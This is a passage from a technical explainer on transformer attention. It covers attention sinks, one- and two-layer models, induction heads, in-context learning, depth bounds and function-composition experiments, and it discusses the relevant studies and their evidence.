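where the sum runs over the other tokens and b(j) = A(j) / (1 − a) are their weights, rescaled to add up to 1. The factor 1 − a works like a volume control. It also equals σ(log Σⱼ exp(s(j)) − s(sink)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and s stands for the attention scores. The volume therefore goes up when the other tokens' scores, taken together, outgrow the sink's. This makes the first column informative after all: it shows how far a head is switched off at each position, and the rest of the row, rescaled, shows what the head draws on when it is on.

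Several large models fit this account. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several of them, and that setting it to exactly zero barely reduces performance. Barbero and colleagues studied a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

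### Why the first token

In GPT-style models, the first token is a convenient place for a sink. Every later position can attend to it, and if it is always the same start marker, its vector is the same for every text.

What makes a token a sink varies by model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the start marker itself matters. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that moving the marker to position 16 produced a sink there. In GPT-2 small, position matters instead. When Ran-Milo and colleagues blanked out the first token's embedding, the sink stayed at 56.1%, but when they replaced the first position's vector with the second's, it fell to 1.7%.

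The sink in GPT-2 has been traced to three parts of the model. The first layer's MLP gives the first position's vector a few very large entries. The key matrix turns those entries into a key that lines up with a learned constant, which GPT-2 adds to every query. Every position therefore gives the first one a high attention score, whatever the text is about. Setting the constant to zero reduced the sink from 56.3% to 25.1%.

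Many other models have no such constant and still have sinks, so the same bright column can come from different circuits. Large entries in the first token's vector may not be essential either. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, retrained GPT-2 Medium to work without layer normalisation. The first token's vector grew to a length of about 3,600 in the original model but stayed between about 300 and 500 in the retrained one. The proportion of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

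### A single-layer model that learns a sink

Fesser and colleagues tested the do-nothing account with a task that requires a head to do nothing for some tokens. Their model has one attention layer with one head and no MLP. Each input is a sequence of 32 tokens, and each token is a list of 64 random numbers. A token is flagged if it lies on one particular side of a fixed plane, as about half of them do. The head must output zero for flagged tokens and a copy of the token for the rest. A head that always output zero would fail, so the model has to learn when to switch the head off.

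Training produced a sink with a value vector near zero in every run. The sink formed fastest when about half the tokens were flagged as requiring a zero output, and more slowly when only a tenth were. A sink also formed when the target for flagged tokens was a weakened copy instead of zero.

In principle, a head could also produce an output of zero by making the other tokens' values cancel the sink's. Fesser and colleagues prove that the other values can cancel only a small sink value when the sink gets nearly all the attention. If the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than (δ + εV) / (1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and V = 8, the limit is about 0.18.

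They then trained a close variant for intervention tests. The head must again leave flagged tokens unchanged, but it must now add the negative of every other token, leaving zero in the residual stream. Position 0 holds a spare token that is the same in every input and doesn't count towards the error. Flagged tokens put 99.29% of their attention on the spare token, and the others put 1.22% there, below the 3.13% that uniform attention would give. The table shows the model's mean squared error after each intervention.

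| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Block attention to the sink and rescale the other weights | 0.144 |

The third row is the most useful for reading attention maps. The attention pattern is the same as in the unchanged model, but the error is 27 times larger. An attention weight of 0.99 can move a lot of information, and in the trained model it moves almost none only because the value at the sink is so small.

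The experiment shows that softmax attention and an occasional need to output nothing are enough to produce a sink, even without language, depth or a long context. It doesn't show that large models have sinks for this reason, since this task required a zero output and the design supplied a token to serve as the sink. It also can't explain why sinks in language models form at the first token, because every position in this model can attend to every other.

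Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) give some evidence that the same pressure acts in deeper models in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. They trained eight-layer models of about a million parameters to look up a value hidden among partly random symbols. When training scored the model's predictions at every position, 31.6% of attention went to the first token. When it scored only the final answer, so that most positions had no output to get right, the share was 4.9%. However, both versions had barely learned the task. They answered correctly only about a third of the time, and picking any value in the text at random would be correct 25% of the time.

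### Limiting how much information mixes

Barbero and colleagues think sinks also help deep models by limiting the mixing of vectors across positions. In the attention-only networks that Dong and colleagues studied, this mixing makes all the vectors converge. A head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing, so it contributes little to the mixing.

The argument depends on a bound for how much a small change to token i can alter the final vector at position j. The bound is a constant times the total weight of all paths from i to j through the layers, computed much as in attention rollout. No path from a later token can pass through the first position, because the first position can't attend to later tokens. Attention to the first token therefore lowers the bound for all other tokens. The derivation ignores the fact that changing a token also changes the attention weights.

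To test this in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. The change had a limited effect on the vectors at other positions when the start token was present. When it was removed, the effect spread much further and the attention maps became much smoother.

One problem with this test is that a model that depends on its start token may break without it. Barbero and colleagues saw this in small models of about 120 million parameters. In one that always had the start token first during training, removing it eliminated the sink but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Similar damage in Gemma could explain some of the extra spreading. A model trained without a fixed start token formed a sink at whatever token came first, in about 65% of its heads.

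The mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama figures fit the first prediction, although those models differ in width and number of heads as well as depth. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same amount of text cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces developed many, and the models reached similar losses. But a longer text also contains more tokens that are irrelevant to a given head, so the do-nothing account may predict this result too.

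The two accounts mostly explain different things. A head switches off by sending its attention to a token with a tiny value vector, and limiting how much tokens mix may be why so many heads in deep models do this. The single-layer experiment rules out the stronger claim that sinks arise only to control mixing across layers, since sinks formed there with only one layer.

### Sinks that carry information

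A sink with a large value vector sends the same vector to every position that attends to it, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. They trained a two-layer model on a task where every token had to add a transformed copy of one selected token, and both layers gave that token over 90% of their attention. When they replaced that token's value vector in the second layer with one from another sequence, the other sequence's content appeared at all positions.

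Both kinds of sink appear in DINOv2, a family of image models. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and zeroing these vectors changed little. Some sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length, and zeroing these changed the final vectors substantially. The two kinds look the same on an attention map. The broadcasts carried less information than the name suggests. Swapping in the sink's value from another image made much less difference than swapping in an ordinary token's value, so most of what the sink sent out was the same for every image.

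In GPT-style models, a fixed start marker can't collect information about the text because it sees only itself. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changed this in existing models by letting the start token attend to the whole prompt in one layer. Attention to the start token in later layers then fell by 2 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model, and average scores on reasoning and comprehension tests rose. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest drop in attention but gained 3.6 points over the best competing method, while Qwen3-VL had the largest drop and gained 1.4. These gains depend partly on choosing the best layer for each model and test. They suggest that later tokens can use information stored at the first position, and that the size of a sink doesn't reliably indicate how much it hurts performance.

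### Removing sinks

If heads need sinks in order to switch off, giving them another way to do so should make sinks disappear. Qiu and colleagues did this with a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position and multiplies with the head's output:

gated output at i = r(i) × σ(W x(i))

In their 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also fell from 6.03 to 5.76, while ungated models with at least as many extra parameters reached 5.95 at best. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. The gain was larger on long texts. Rizwan and colleagues cite scores from Qiu and colleagues of 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a long-context test.

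Most of the improvement in perplexity probably doesn't come from removing the sink. When all heads shared the same gate values, the first token kept 30.1% of the attention, but perplexity fell to 5.80, achieving about 85% of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute things that its value and output matrices alone can't.

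Gating makes attention maps look cleaner but not necessarily easier to interpret. Fu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-Next, a gated model from Alibaba, some heads are consistently active while many others do very little, as in models with sinks. In an ordinary model, the map shows which heads are idle because their attention goes to the first token. In a gated model, an idle head's map can be full of plausible links between words even though the gate multiplies the head's output by 0.05, so anyone reading the map also has to check the gate.

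As a different remedy, GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gives each head a learned number that enters the softmax as an extra score that belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. Fu and colleagues' maps of GPT-OSS show no sink at the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in another model, the extra score absorbed the attention in some heads while the first token remained a sink in others. The developers left the extra score out of the final design.

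In image models, removing one kind of sink can increase the other. Fesser and colleagues found that gating reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. When they added a separate route for shared information and penalised attention for carrying it, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53. The model with that route and no gate also had few broadcast sinks, but its ImageNet classification accuracy dropped from 60.2% to 54.9%.

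Gating had no clear effect on attention to the first token in Rizwan and colleagues' million-parameter models. The first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1% with gating, but separate runs of the same ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates were still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

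## Predicting text with one attention layer or two

Models the size of BERT or Llama are too large to analyze in full, so Elhage and colleagues started with language models that have only one or two attention layers and no MLPs. These models are simple enough to write out as a formula. The one-layer models store simple associations between tokens. In the two-layer models, attention heads can combine to find a repeated passage and continue it.

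### Reading a one-layer model from its weights

The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. With a single layer, the logits at position i are

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · W_U W_OV,ₕ W_E t(j)

Here t(i) is the token at position i, W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the final readout matrix, Aₕ is the attention pattern of head h, and W_OV,ₕ is that head's output-value matrix.

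The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can only store which tokens tend to follow which. It often represents pairs that no general rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

The remaining terms belong to the heads, each of which reduces to its two tables over the vocabulary. Together, the tables link an earlier token A, the current token B and a possible next token C, forming a skip-trigram, a rule of the form "A earlier, B now, so C next". Elhage and colleagues found such rules by searching the weights for large entries, without running the model on any text. In one, "Israel" earlier and "K" now make "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Other rules compensate for quirks of the tokeniser. A name like "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the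 start of a paragraph. Some heads at "R" attend back to the complete name and predict "alph".

Most heads mainly copy, meaning that when they attend to a token, they make that token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues detected this from the eigenvalues of each head's output-value table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied. However, a head whose table has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to. Copying is a crude way to adapt to a text, and it can also pass on an instruction, as when a one-layer model copies a token that names its task.

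### What skip-trigrams get wrong

A head has one table linking A to B and another linking A to C, but no table linking all three tokens. Suppose a head learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". If full attention to "keep" would add 4 to both logits, and "in" and "at" each give it half their attention, the head adds 2 to both logits after either word. So it promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as much as the correct phrases. The direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in", but it does so by the same amount whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues found many errors like this in the weights, but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

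Skip-trigrams are also an incomplete description of a one-layer model, because tokens compete for attention. Suppose a model reads a phrase followed by a colon, and must output "positive" after "very good" or "not bad" and "negative" after "very bad" or "not good". Let v, n, g and b be the amounts by which "very", "not", "good" and "bad" favour "positive" through skip-trigrams. Then v + g and n + b must be above zero, while v + b and n + g must be below zero. This is impossible, because each pair of sums adds up to v + n + g + b, which would have to be both above and below zero.

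A one-layer model with two heads can still solve the task. The first head attends to "not" if it is present and copies nothing from it. Otherwise, it attends to "good" or "bad" and outputs the usual verdict. The second head does the same with "very", but otherwise outputs the opposite verdict. In each phrase, one of the two heads switches off by using an ordinary word as a sink. A large entry for "good" in a head's output-value table therefore doesn't show when the head uses it. Finding out requires knowing what else is likely to be in the text. Informal tests suggest that skip-trigrams describe trained one-layer language models only moderately well.

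### How two heads form an induction head

In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that the most important link between the layers ran from one first-layer head to the keys of several second-layer heads. The first-layer head mostly attends to the previous token. The second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

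Take the text "Vera Lund met Vera", which the model should continue with "Lund". The previous-token head first adds to each position a copy of the token before it. The induction head's query at the last position then looks for "Vera", and its keys are based on what the previous-token head added. If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, the last row of the induction head's attention pattern looks like this:

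| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | nothing | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | Vera | start marker | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Lund | Vera | 6 | 0.99 |
| 3 | met | Lund | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | Vera | met | 0 | 0.0025 |

The head puts nearly all its attention on "Lund" and copies it, raising its logit. The score has roughly the form

s(i, j) ≈ t(i)ᵀ M t(j − 1)

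where M combines the weights of both heads and is large when the two tokens are the same. The formula contains t(j − 1) but not t(j). "Lund" receives the attention, but only the "Vera" before it determines that it does.

The second map is therefore misleading without the first. The head would attend to "seven" just as strongly if the text were "Vera seven met Vera", but a reader who sees only "Vera" attending to "Lund" might think the head links first names to surnames. The first map shows each token attending to its neighbour, but not that another head uses this to find repetitions. Gradients may not reveal the link either. With 99% of the attention on one token, a small change in its key hardly changes the weights, so the gradient can make the earlier "Vera" look unimportant.

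The heads' behaviour on repeated random tokens and their weights both support this account. In every induction head, the table that matches tokens and the table that copies them both have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues chose these heads for their strong link to the previous-token head, but a strong link doesn't guarantee that a head matches tokens. They later corrected a bug in their measure of these links. The link to the previous-token head remained just as important, but two of the induction heads turned out to also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

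An induction head can produce the same attention map through a different mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work with positions instead. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. The earlier head's map looks quite different from that of a previous-token head.

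### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones because the models have more context to use. Olsson and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning and measure it as the loss (prediction error) at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. They followed 34 models through training to test whether induction heads cause most in-context learning.

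In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A loss 0.4 nats lower means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability (e^0.4), as a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

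To test whether the connection is causal, Olsson and colleagues gave models "smeared" keys, which mix each position's key with the one before it:

new k(j) = σ(α) k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) k(j − 1)

Each head learns its own α. A key can now contain information about the previous token, so one layer can do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. So giving heads access to the previous token is enough to produce the improvement in small models, though larger models may also use other mechanisms.

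Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads. It also fell in small models with MLPs, but there it is harder to say how much the heads contribute, because the MLPs process their outputs. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They rated their evidence as follows:

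| Models | Induction heads contribute | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The timing is weak evidence for large models. Some had only 15 snapshots across all of training, and the jump might mark the point where a model learns to link its layers, which would allow many other mechanisms to form too. Removing heads one at a time can also understate their importance if several heads do the same job, or if one induction behaviour is split across several.

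Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head attended to the matching word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads passed the test on repeated random tokens. These examples make it plausible that induction heads support more general learning, but they don't show how much of that learning the heads account for.

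Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used the more common meaning of in-context learning, picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Their main alternative to induction heads was function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

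Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on the function-vector heads. The strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads were mostly different, with no overlap in seven of the models. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores, so removing induction heads could easily remove some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

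The difference in loss between early and late tokens gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as the models grew. The two studies measured different abilities, so they disagree less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues' explanation may still hold for much of the improvement in loss, but few-shot learning in large models seems to need something else. Yin and Steinhardt also found that some heads changed from induction heads to function-vector heads during training, while none changed in the other direction. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one, but their ablations of finished models can't test this.

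### Tasks that need more layers

An ordinary single layer can't form an induction head in the way described above because each key contains only its own token. Sanford and colleagues proved a more general limit. To solve the induction task on n tokens, a one-layer transformer needs

h · m · p ≥ c · n

where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension, p the number of bits of precision and c a fixed constant. The bound holds even if the MLP after the attention layer can compute anything. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and about log n bits of precision.

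The proof uses a text that alternates between markers and data bits and ends in a question mark. One of the markers is also a question mark, and the correct answer is the bit that follows it. As in the indexing task, each head weights the data bits in the same proportions no matter which bit is the answer. Across all heads, the resulting averages hold roughly h · m · p bits of information. The model must be able to recover any data bit from these averages, so h · m · p has to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

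This bound, like the limit on composing two functions, matters mainly for long inputs or narrow layers. Olsson and colleagues studied models that took inputs of at most 512 tokens, so the bound alone probably doesn't explain why their one-layer models failed.

More layers help when a task consists of several lookups. In "b d a b c a", one lookup from the final "a" gives "b", because "b" followed the earlier "a". A second lookup from that "b" gives "d". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k lookups. This is far fewer than one layer per lookup because each extra layer can double the number of lookups. For example, once every position has found where four lookups lead, one more layer can combine two of these results to find where eight lead. Assuming a standard conjecture about parallel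 computing, they also proved that the number of layers must grow in proportion to log k when the model is narrow enough.

Trained models behaved much as the formula predicts. On sequences of 100 letters, four-layer models handled up to four lookups, five-layer models up to eight, and six-layer models up to sixteen, the largest number tested. Their attention patterns also resembled the intermediate jumps in the proof.

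But different models can solve such a task in different ways. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained three 12-layer models with one head per layer to follow chains of three lookups. In each model, the first useful head joined the two tokens of every pair, much like a previous-token head, but the rest of the circuit differed between models. Muşat worked out the circuits from the attention maps and checked them with ablations. The models learned the chains only when they were also trained to give the intermediate answers.

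These longer chains suggest that any fixed number of layers has limits, but the lower bound for narrow models rests on an unproven conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for GPT-style models without relying on a conjecture. For any fixed L, there is a task of composing L functions that a small model with L + 1 layers can solve, while a model with L layers must grow in size as a power of the input length. The bound is extremely weak at practical lengths, because it rules out L layers only when h · d · p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where d is the dimension of each head. For two layers and a million tokens, this threshold is about 1.06, and h · d · p is larger than that in any real model.

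Two layers are also enough for some harder versions of the induction task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can implement induction heads that match any number of the most recent tokens instead of just the last one. It reports that earlier constructions with one head per layer needed three layers to cover all these cases.

A proof that a model can represent a solution doesn't show that the model will learn it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with results from trained models and found that predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. One exception was repeated lookup, which one theory predicts transformers will find hard. The theory treats attention as a plain average over earlier tokens, so it can't describe a head that searches for a matching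 token. But small transformers trained on the task did it correctly, even on sequences longer than those in training.

### Smeared keys against a second layer

Smeared keys let one layer do the induction task, but a one-layer model that uses them may still work differently from a two-layer model. An informal experiment compared the two using attention-only models with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. The models had to predict 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block repeated four times.

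On new sequences of this kind, the smeared one-layer model had a loss of 1.24 and the two-layer model 1.40. Perfect copying would give a loss of 0.7 to 0.8, depending on whether the first letter counts, so neither model had fully learned the task. The weights also showed that the direct path in both models made a letter less likely to appear twice in a row. Random text usually doesn't repeat a letter immediately, but blocks such as AABBCC do, and on these the loss rose to 2.31 in both models.

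The experimenter then used sequences that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, which no training sequence did. The table shows the loss on the last twelve letters for two ways of continuing these sequences.

| Continuation | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first block twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Repeat the second block twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Guessing evenly among 26 letters would give a loss of 3.26, so at 6.42 the two-layer model was confidently predicting the wrong letters. The experimenter had expected this model to return to the first block, because its attention patterns suggested it looks for the earliest copy of the next letter.

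The attention patterns were a poorer guide to the smeared model. They suggested that its main rule was to copy the letter five places before the current one, which works whenever a block repeats every six letters. But if the sequence returns to XYZRST after ABCDEF, this rule gets the next six letters wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of only 0.99. An induction head would do well in both cases, since after the first letter it only has to find where the current letter appeared before and copy the letter that followed it. The smeared model may therefore have been matching letters at least part of the time.

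## Composing functions: a one-layer model in place of a twelve-layer one

Finding a repeated passage takes two ordinary attention layers, but some tasks that look harder take only one, as long as the model outputs its intermediate results. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, 2023) trained transformers to apply several functions to an input, one after another. The attention maps of their main 12-layer model were hard to read, so they trained a one-layer model on the same task and read its map instead.

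### The task

Each input has five task tokens, which name five functions, followed by six data tokens drawn from ten symbols. The model must apply the first function to the data, the second to the result, and so on. In most experiments the functions are bijections, here one-to-one lookup tables for the ten symbols, and each function applies its table to all six data tokens. If a table turns 3 into 7 and 8 into 1, then "3 8 3 3 8 8" becomes "7 1 7 7 1 1".

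Each of the five places in the sequence has four functions of its own, plus the identity, which changes nothing. There are therefore 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 functions, and 5^5 = 3,125 ways to pick one for every place. Ramesh and colleagues call these combinations in-order compositions. They trained a model on a small sample of these compositions and tested for compositional generalisation by checking whether it got the others right.

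The model's output has one of two formats. In the step-by-step format, it contains the six symbols that each function produces, 30 in all. In the direct format, it contains only the last six. Accuracy is the share of the last six symbols that are correct, so guessing gives 10%.

### Which compositions the model learns

The table shows the accuracy of 12-layer models, averaged over all 3,125 compositions, including those used in training. The last column is what a model would score if it memorised the training compositions perfectly and guessed on the rest.

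| Compositions in training | Step-by-step | Direct | Memorising and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | – | 11% |
| 50 | 98% | – | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 9% | 13% |
| 500 | – | 21% | 24% |
| 1,000 | – | 38% | 39% |
| 2,000 | – | 66% | 68% |

In the step-by-step format, training on 50 to 100 compositions was enough for the models to handle nearly all the others. In the direct format, accuracy stays close to the values in the last column, so the models seem to have learned nothing that carries over to new compositions of bijections.

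Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, got the same result more cleanly by scoring only new compositions. Their three-layer models composed two to six bijections almost perfectly in the step-by-step format and scored exactly zero in the direct format. The paper offers two reasons why Ramesh and colleagues' direct scores were higher than zero: the averages included training compositions, and the identity function can make two differently written compositions give the same outputs. The first reason is enough to explain the numbers in the table. The second probably doesn't apply, because each of Ramesh and colleagues' functions belongs to one place, so the 3,125 compositions should all be different.

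Equivalence does matter in other tasks. With functions such as sorting a string or picking out its vowels, Pruthi and colleagues found that direct models scored 4% when no test composition had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did. Ramesh and colleagues found a case where direct models generalise to compositions that amount to a new function, so Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct models can't do this is too strong. When one function was a bijection and the other a permutation, which reorders the six tokens, direct training on 250 of the 625 combinations gave 99% accuracy over all 625. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this works because a bijection changes only the tokens' values and a permutation only their positions.

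The step-by-step format has limits too. Models trained on each function only on its own, with the identity in the other four places, scored 14%. Adding ten in-order compositions to this training set raised the score to 93%. Models also had trouble with functions in unfamiliar places. If any of the 21 functions can go in any place, there are 21^5, or about 4.1 million, compositions. A model trained on 100 in-order compositions got every in-order composition right, but scored 10 to 13%, about chance, when even one function was out of place. Models trained on 100 out-of-order compositions, ten in-order ones and the single functions scored 48 to 83% on compositions with misplaced functions. Pruthi and colleagues similarly found that their step-by-step models got worse as the places where functions appeared in the test moved away from those in training.

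### The map of the one-layer model

A one-layer transformer trained on 50 compositions in the step-by-step format also generalised to the other in-order compositions. To get a readable map, Ramesh and colleagues kept the five task tokens fixed, ran the model on 1,000 random sets of data tokens and averaged the attention maps.

In the rows where the model writes its results, the averaged map has two bright cells, one for the current step's task token and one for the data token that the function has to convert. The map looked the same for other choices of task tokens. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the attention layer selects the function and the MLP applies it, though in the abstract for the 2024 conference proceedings they write, a little more cautiously, that the attention layers "seem to select" the function.

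One layer is enough because every input has the same layout. When the model is about to write the first symbol of a new result, its current position holds the last symbol of the previous result, and the symbol it has to convert is five places back. The distance is the same for the other five symbols. The task token for each step is also always in the same place. A head can therefore find both tokens by position, whereas an induction head needs information about what came before each token.

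### A composition traced by hand

Ramesh and colleagues also chose weights by hand for a one-layer model that solves a simplified version of the task, with three functions and a single data token. The model's attention has no softmax, so the attention weights in a row don't have to add up to 1.

Suppose there are three symbols, A, B and C, and three functions. F swaps A and B. G turns A into B, B into C and C into A. H swaps B and C. The input is "F G H A", and the model should write B, then C, then B.

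The first three positions have position vectors at right angles to one another, and the next three positions reuse the same vectors in the same order. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of their position vectors, which is 1 if the vectors are the same and 0 if they differ. Position 4 therefore attends to position 1 and itself, position 5 to position 2 and itself, and position 6 to position 3 and itself.

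| Position | Token | Attends to | Stream after attention | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | F and itself | A + F | B |
| 5 | B | G and itself | B + G | C |
| 6 | C | H and itself | C + H | B |

The MLP works like a lookup table, with one hidden unit for each pair of a function and a symbol. A unit's input goes up by 1 if its symbol is present and down by 1 if a function other than its own is present, and the unit is active only if the total is above zero. At position 4, the unit for F and A gets 1, the unit for G and A gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the unit for F and B gets 0. The active unit adds B − A − F to the stream, which leaves only B. The model outputs B, which becomes the token at position 5, and the same weights handle the next step.

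No weight in this model is specific to a combination of functions. A model that handles every pair correctly therefore gets every composition right, which would explain how 50 examples can be enough for 3,125. The full task has 21 × 10 = 210 pairs, so the construction needs at least 210 hidden units, while the trained models needed about 500.

The bright cells in the trained model's attention map match those in this construction, and Ramesh and colleagues say the two line up remarkably well. But the matching cells don't all have the same function, and the map can't show this difference. In the construction, the head's output-value part keeps only information about task tokens, so position 4 copies nothing when it attends to itself, and the symbol A reaches the MLP through the residual connection. In the trained model, the symbol to convert is five places back, so the head has to copy it.

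### How far the map supports the account

Averaging can hide variation between inputs. A head that attends only to one token on half of the inputs and only to another on the other half has the same average map as a head that always splits its attention evenly between the two. However, attention weights can't be negative and each row adds to 1, which limits how much variation an average can hide. If two cells together hold 0.99 of a row on average, then at most one input in ten can have less than 0.90 there. We can infer much less from the average about how the head divides its attention between the two cells on individual inputs. Ramesh and colleagues don't report how much the weights vary between inputs.

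If the weights are almost constant, this is good evidence for the second half of the account, that the MLP applies the function. With constant weights, the attention layer only adds a contribution from the task token to one from the symbol. A sum like this can't compute both "keep" and "swap", even on just two symbols, for the same reason that skip-trigrams can't handle all four combinations of "very" or "not" with "good" or "bad". Something nonlinear has to combine the function and the symbol, and the MLP is the only part of the model well suited to that.

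There is also some indirect evidence that the hard part for other architectures is fetching the function. Ramesh and colleagues trained recurrent networks (LSTMs) on 50 compositions. Several learned the training compositions almost perfectly, but none scored above 29% on new ones. When each task token came right before the step that needed it, the best LSTM reached 88.5%, though it was trained on 100 compositions instead of 50.

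Ramesh and colleagues didn't test this account with an intervention. They ablated no heads, and they would have learned little from removing the only head of a one-layer model, since the model needs it. A more informative test would replace what the head copies from the third task token with what it would copy from the token for a different function. If the account is right, the model should then apply that other function at the third step and compute the remaining steps normally.

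The failure on out-of-order compositions is a more serious problem. The hand-built model would handle them, because its head finds task tokens by position and its MLP works the same way at every step. The trained 12-layer model fails, so it can't be using exactly this method. It may attend to "a function from the third group" instead of "the third task token". For in-order compositions these are the same token, so both methods would give the same map. Selecting by group is plausible because functions from the same group have similar learned embeddings when all the training compositions are in order. Alternatively, the MLPs may have learned each function only for the step where it normally occurs. The map is compatible with both possibilities, so it explains why the model generalises to new in-order compositions but not why it fails on out-of-order ones.

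### From one layer back to twelve

Ramesh and colleagues compared the one-layer model with deeper ones by applying each model's final readout to the residual stream after every attention layer and MLP. This shows how early the correct symbol can be read off. In the one-layer model, accuracy didn't rise after the attention layer but rose sharply after the MLP. In the 12-layer model, it rose sharply after the MLPs in the last few layers and rarely after attention.

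They repeated this with models of up to 60 layers, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. The text says accuracy jumps after MLPs at every depth, but the caption of the plot for these models says it jumps after attention layers. The caption is probably wrong, since the main text, the appendix and the caption for the 12-layer model all say MLPs. It might be left over from earlier work. The abstract of a 2023 workshop paper, *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, says that attention layers in the latter half of the model "seem critical". Either way, this method can only detect a result once it is in a form the final readout can use, so an earlier layer could have computed the result in some other form.

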